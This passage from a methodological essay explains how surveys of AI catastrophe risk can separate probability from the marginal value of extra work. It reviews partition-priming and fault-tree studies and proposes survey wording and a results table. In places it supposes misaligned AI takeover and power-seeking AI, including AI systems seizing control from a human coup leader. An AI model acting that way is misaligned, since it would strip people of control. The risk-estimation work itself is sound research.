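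On the other hand, Davidson volunteered reasons to doubt his own scenario. A real military would use hundreds of AI systems built for particular weapons, and it might be very hard to hide one person's control in all of them. Military staff would also be looking for signs of foreign interference and might discover the plot. If his wish for more work on coups were driving his estimate, we would expect him to play down these obstacles. His reasoning shows no clear sign that his priorities raised his estimate, but a figure this rough could be several percentage points too high without anyone being able to tell.

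Estimates of misaligned takeover need the same scrutiny. For years, researchers wrote detailed accounts of how AI systems might escape control and much less about how people might use AI to seize power. The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett included three scenarios for misaligned AI and none specifically for human takeover. If detail makes a danger seem more likely, older estimates may have exaggerated the share of risk that comes from misaligned takeover. Some of the recent rise in concern about coups could then be correcting that bias instead of introducing a new one.

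## Asking for and reporting the two quantities separately

Anyone surveying people about AI risk can get both quantities by asking each person about the danger first and then about extra effort. Someone publishing a personal estimate can answer the same questions.

### What to ask, and in what order

The instructions should fix the outcome, the period and the amount of preventive work, because each of these can change the answers. They could read:

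"A catastrophe here means an event that kills most people or permanently takes away nearly everyone's say over the future. Count it only if it begins before 2047 and would not have happened without AI. If you expect more than one, count the first. Assume that preventive work continues at its present level."

The questions then follow in this order.

| Quantity | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Total probability | What is the probability that such a catastrophe happens? |
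| Shares of the probability | Imagine 100 futures in which it happens. In how many is the cause misaligned takeover, human takeover, misuse, a combination of these, or something else? Your answers should add up to 100. |
| Severity | If a misaligned takeover counts as 100, how bad would each of the others be? You may go above 100. |
| Tractability | If twice as many people worked on this risk from now on, what percentage of it would disappear? |
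| Marginal value | One more capable person could work equally well on any of these risks, and everybody else carries on as before. Where would that person prevent the most harm? |

Whoever analyses the survey should multiply the total, share and severity for each respondent, to get each cause's expected harm, before taking a median.

Respondents need a rule for overlaps. One workable rule is to choose "a combination" whenever the catastrophe needed at least two of the listed causes. That answer would cover a coup leader who uses AI systems to seize a country, which the systems later take for themselves. Respondents can name the causes in a follow-up question, so that readers who prefer to split the combinations can recalculate the shares.

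The question about one more person is about a growing workforce, where nobody has to stop working on another risk. For a fixed workforce, the question could be, "The number of people stays the same. Which move of one person from one risk to another, if any, would prevent the most harm?" Attendees at the 2026 summit had to guess which situation "on the current margin" meant.

Respondents shouldn't see the last two questions until they have submitted their answers to the first three, and they shouldn't be able to go back. Otherwise their views on neglect could affect the probabilities they give, just as thinking about dating affected students' ratings of their happiness.

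### Causes that people forget

People can answer the same question differently depending on which causes they are shown. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on why cars fail to start. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

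Other students saw a diagram with three branches missing. Their figure for "other" should have grown to include everything the full diagram listed under those branches. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the shorter diagram | Missing branches | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shorter one | What it should have been |
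|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% among the first group of students. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics' figures look somewhat better, since they moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students with the same diagram, but both groups were small.

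If a survey lists misaligned takeover, misuse and "other", respondents are therefore likely to assign too little probability to human takeover, even if they would take it seriously when reminded of it.

In a second study, people who saw a shorter diagram also thought that cars were less likely overall to fail to start. This is a reason to ask for the total probability of a catastrophe before showing any list. Respondents can then revise their total if the list reminds them of something, and the survey's publisher can report both figures.

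### The pull towards equal shares

As another explanation besides forgetting, Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people start by giving every option on a list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. With four options they start near 25% each, and with five near 20%.

Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research*, describe several of these experiments. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to make such judgements, gave probabilities for how many members the society would have in five years. Half saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one range above 1,000. The other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

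MBA students did the same for two stock indices. When "4,000 or below" was one of four ranges, the median student gave it 25% for both indices. When the same values were split into three of the four ranges, the median total was 75% for the Jakarta index and 50% for the NASDAQ. The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and their median answers exactly matched an equal split across the four ranges. Knowing more about the NASDAQ reduced the effect, but the median still doubled.

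Another of the experiments helps to separate this pull from forgetting. The researchers asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would be the next to top a business school ranking. Naming Harvard, Stanford and other obvious candidates inside that one option did not raise the probability people gave it, but giving each school its own line did. The estimates rose because the alternatives took up more lines, not because people were reminded of schools they had forgotten.

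The wording of a question can have a similar effect without any list. University of Chicago undergraduates gave a median probability of 30% when asked whether the next Sunday would be hotter than any other day that week, but 15% when asked whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, while the second suggests seven. Asking "Will misaligned AI be the cause, or something else?" could similarly pull answers towards 50%.

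Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated the studies behind this result with 603 Americans. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that seven of the replication's eleven estimated effects went in the original direction but were smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. The effect seems to be real, but people designing surveys of AI risk shouldn't assume that it is as strong as the early experiments suggested.

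A tendency to split probability equally among the listed options could already have affected some well-known figures. In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, three of the six options were about misaligned AI and together got a median of 50%, which is what an equal split would produce. Respondents didn't all split their answers equally, since 96% of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less. But the survey used only one list of options, so nobody can tell how much the 50% depended on that list.

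Dividing a problem into steps can shift estimates too. A 2021 report on power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy multiplied the probabilities of several steps leading to catastrophe. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected that this treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe instead of reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely, which may make estimates too low. A survey could ask half its respondents for the probability of catastrophe and the other half for the probability of reaching such a state. The two needn't add up to 100%, because humanity might be in neither position by the end of the period, but if respondents gave both a high probability, they would need to reconcile their answers.

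### Reducing the effect of the list

Telling people that the categories are arbitrary doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment on college financial aid, participants read this and knew that they could give any category 0% or 100%. They still gave 96% of the aid to families earning up to $75,000 when five of the six income categories covered those families, but only 48% when one category did.

Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. Choosing knowledgeable respondents helps more. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors when causes were missing from a fault tree, though they still didn't adjust completely. But there are no past AI takeovers to learn from, so even specialists may be closer to the students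 guessing about Jakarta than to those guessing about the NASDAQ.

Fox, Bardolet and Lieb recommend asking about the same possibilities with several sets of categories and then reconciling the answers. For AI risk, one version of a survey could list three kinds of misaligned takeover and a single line for human takeover, while another could list three kinds of human takeover and a single line for misaligned takeover. The survey could ask respondents who see both versions to explain any difference between their answers. If each respondent sees only one, the publisher should report the results for each version as well as the average.

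With two versions, it is also possible to estimate the size of the pull. Suppose misaligned takeover gets an average of 52% when it is one of three causes, and 47% when the other two causes are split up so that it is one of six. Suppose also that each answer is a mixture of the respondents' real opinion, s, and an equal split, which has weight w:

52 = (1 − w) × s + w × 33.3

47 = (1 − w) × s + w × 16.7

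Subtracting one equation from the other gives w = 0.3, and s is then 60%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar weighted sum to reduce this bias. The correction assumes that the pull is equally strong with both lists and that the longer list doesn't remind people of anything new, so it is better to publish the 60% alongside the 52% and the 47% than in place of them.

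Any cause that respondents are likely to consider important, such as a war that AI makes worse, needs its own line, separate from "Something else". The business school experiment suggests that adding examples in brackets won't be enough. Respondents can also write in their own causes before they see the list, and give each one its own number. Randomising the order of the causes prevents the same risk from always benefiting from being first.

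The same pull affects decisions about money, so it also matters for the question about extra effort. In another experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, two groups of executive MBA students divided the same company's investment budget. One group divided it between three product divisions and gave health care a median share of 33%. The other divided it between six regional units, one of which was health care, and gave health care a median of 20%. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that effects of this kind were weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart.

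A survey that asks people to divide $100 million between three AI risks may get answers close to a third for each, whatever people think about marginal value. Asking which risk one more person should work on avoids this, because respondents have to pick one. But it doesn't show how much better they think that choice is.

### A table for publishing the results

The table below reports both quantities for risks A and B from the earlier example, in which A causes three times as much harm but has nine times as many people working on it. It also assumes that the two risks have a total probability of 20% over twenty years, are equally bad, and never occur together.

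| Risk | Probability | Severity | Share of expected harm | Effort assumption | Present effort | Tractability | Value of next worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 100 | 75% | Present level | 900 people | 0.1% | 0.0083% |
| B | 5% | 100 | 25% | Present level | 100 people | 0.1% | 0.025% |

Tractability here is the percentage of the risk that 1% more effort would remove. It equals the answer to the doubling question, divided by 69. The last column gives the percentage of the total expected harm that one more worker would avert. The next worker on B has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, compared with about 1 in 60,000 for the next worker on A.

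Anyone quoting the table can take the relative danger from the fourth column and the case for more work from the last. The columns in between show why the order of the risks changes. The effort assumption has its own column so readers can check that it is the same for both risks.

The text around the table should define the outcome and who counts as a worker. If only 300 of A's 900 people do work relevant to A, an additional worker is equally valuable on either risk.

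### What authors should disclose

Readers can judge an estimate better if they know which risk its author works on, how long they have worked on it, and roughly how many hours they have spent on each of the other risks. An author might write, "I have worked on human takeover for two years. I have spent about 100 hours studying misaligned takeover and five hours on biological weapons." Respondents to the 2020 survey had to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. That rule excluded some of the weakest guesses, but publishing the hours would also let readers compare respondents who had spent one hour on a scenario with those who had spent a thousand.

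People often choose to work on a risk because they already think it is high, so readers shouldn't automatically discount a biosecurity researcher's estimate of biological risk. In a survey with many respondents, though, the publisher can compare answers across fields. If people in every field rank their own risk first, the overall average partly reflects how many people from each field took part.

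An author who publishes a probability for one risk should also publish the total risk, so that readers can work out the first risk's share of it. In his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. A commenter asked him for his estimates of total existential risk from AI and of existential risk from all sources.

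The commenter gave three reasons. The totals help people set priorities between risks. They also guard against narrow definitions, since an author can lower the figure for misaligned AI by moving some cases into a broader category. And some people are more optimistic than others about everything, so their rankings of the risks are easier to compare than their probabilities.

The definition in Carlsmith's report leaves out power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all of his premises. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for these, which is a fifth to two fifths of his original estimate.

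Estimates also need dates. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, notes that Carlsmith raised his figure to more than 10% a year later. An author who changes an estimate should say why, so that readers can tell whether the reason was new evidence about the danger or a new opinion about where people should work.

### What the extra questions cost

The full set of questions requires 14 answers for three named risks, and busy people may give up or start guessing. A shorter version could drop severity and tractability, leaving seven answers. Its publisher could report shares of the probability, but not shares of the expected harm. Another option is to ask everyone about the total, the shares and the next worker, and ask a random half of them the other questions.

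Numbers can also make a vague opinion look precise. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he was thinking about, and his low and high assumptions gave a range from about 0.1% to 40%. Readers learn much more from that range than from "5%" alone. Using words instead doesn't solve the problem, because people can disagree about what the words mean without noticing. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told the report's reviewers that even rough probabilities were preferable to words such as "plausible" and "significant risk".

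The tractability estimates are the least reliable in the table. Critics can fairly object that multiplying a careful probability by a guess produces another guess, and that readers will quote it anyway. But anyone who recommends working on B instead of A is already assuming something about tractability, even if they don't state it. Given the numbers in the table, they must think B is more than a third as tractable as A.

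Publishing that threshold is often better than publishing a single figure for marginal value, because it is easier to judge whether B is at least a third as tractable as A than to defend 0.1% for both. If the author thinks B could be anywhere from ten times less tractable than A to ten times more, the value of the next worker on B ranges from 0.0025% to 0.25%. A's 0.0083% lies inside that range, so the author should leave the last column blank and say that the estimates don't determine where the next person should work.

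### When a sentence is enough

People rarely need the table in a conversation or an interview. They can say, "I think misaligned takeover is the larger danger, but one more person would probably do more good working on human takeover, because so few people work on it." That sentence ranks the risks on both quantities and explains why the rankings differ. Saying only "Human takeover is a top priority" leaves out both the rankings and the explanation. Davidson's remark that coups were perhaps second in importance but first on the margin worked in the same way as the longer sentence.

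A sentence is also better than a table when the author has no numbers and would have to invent them. But a sentence isn't enough when somebody has to divide a budget, combine several people's opinions or check later whether an estimate has changed. A funder who hears that misaligned takeover is "larger" can't tell whether it accounts for 55% of the harm or 95%, and the best long-run division of the money would be very different in the two cases.
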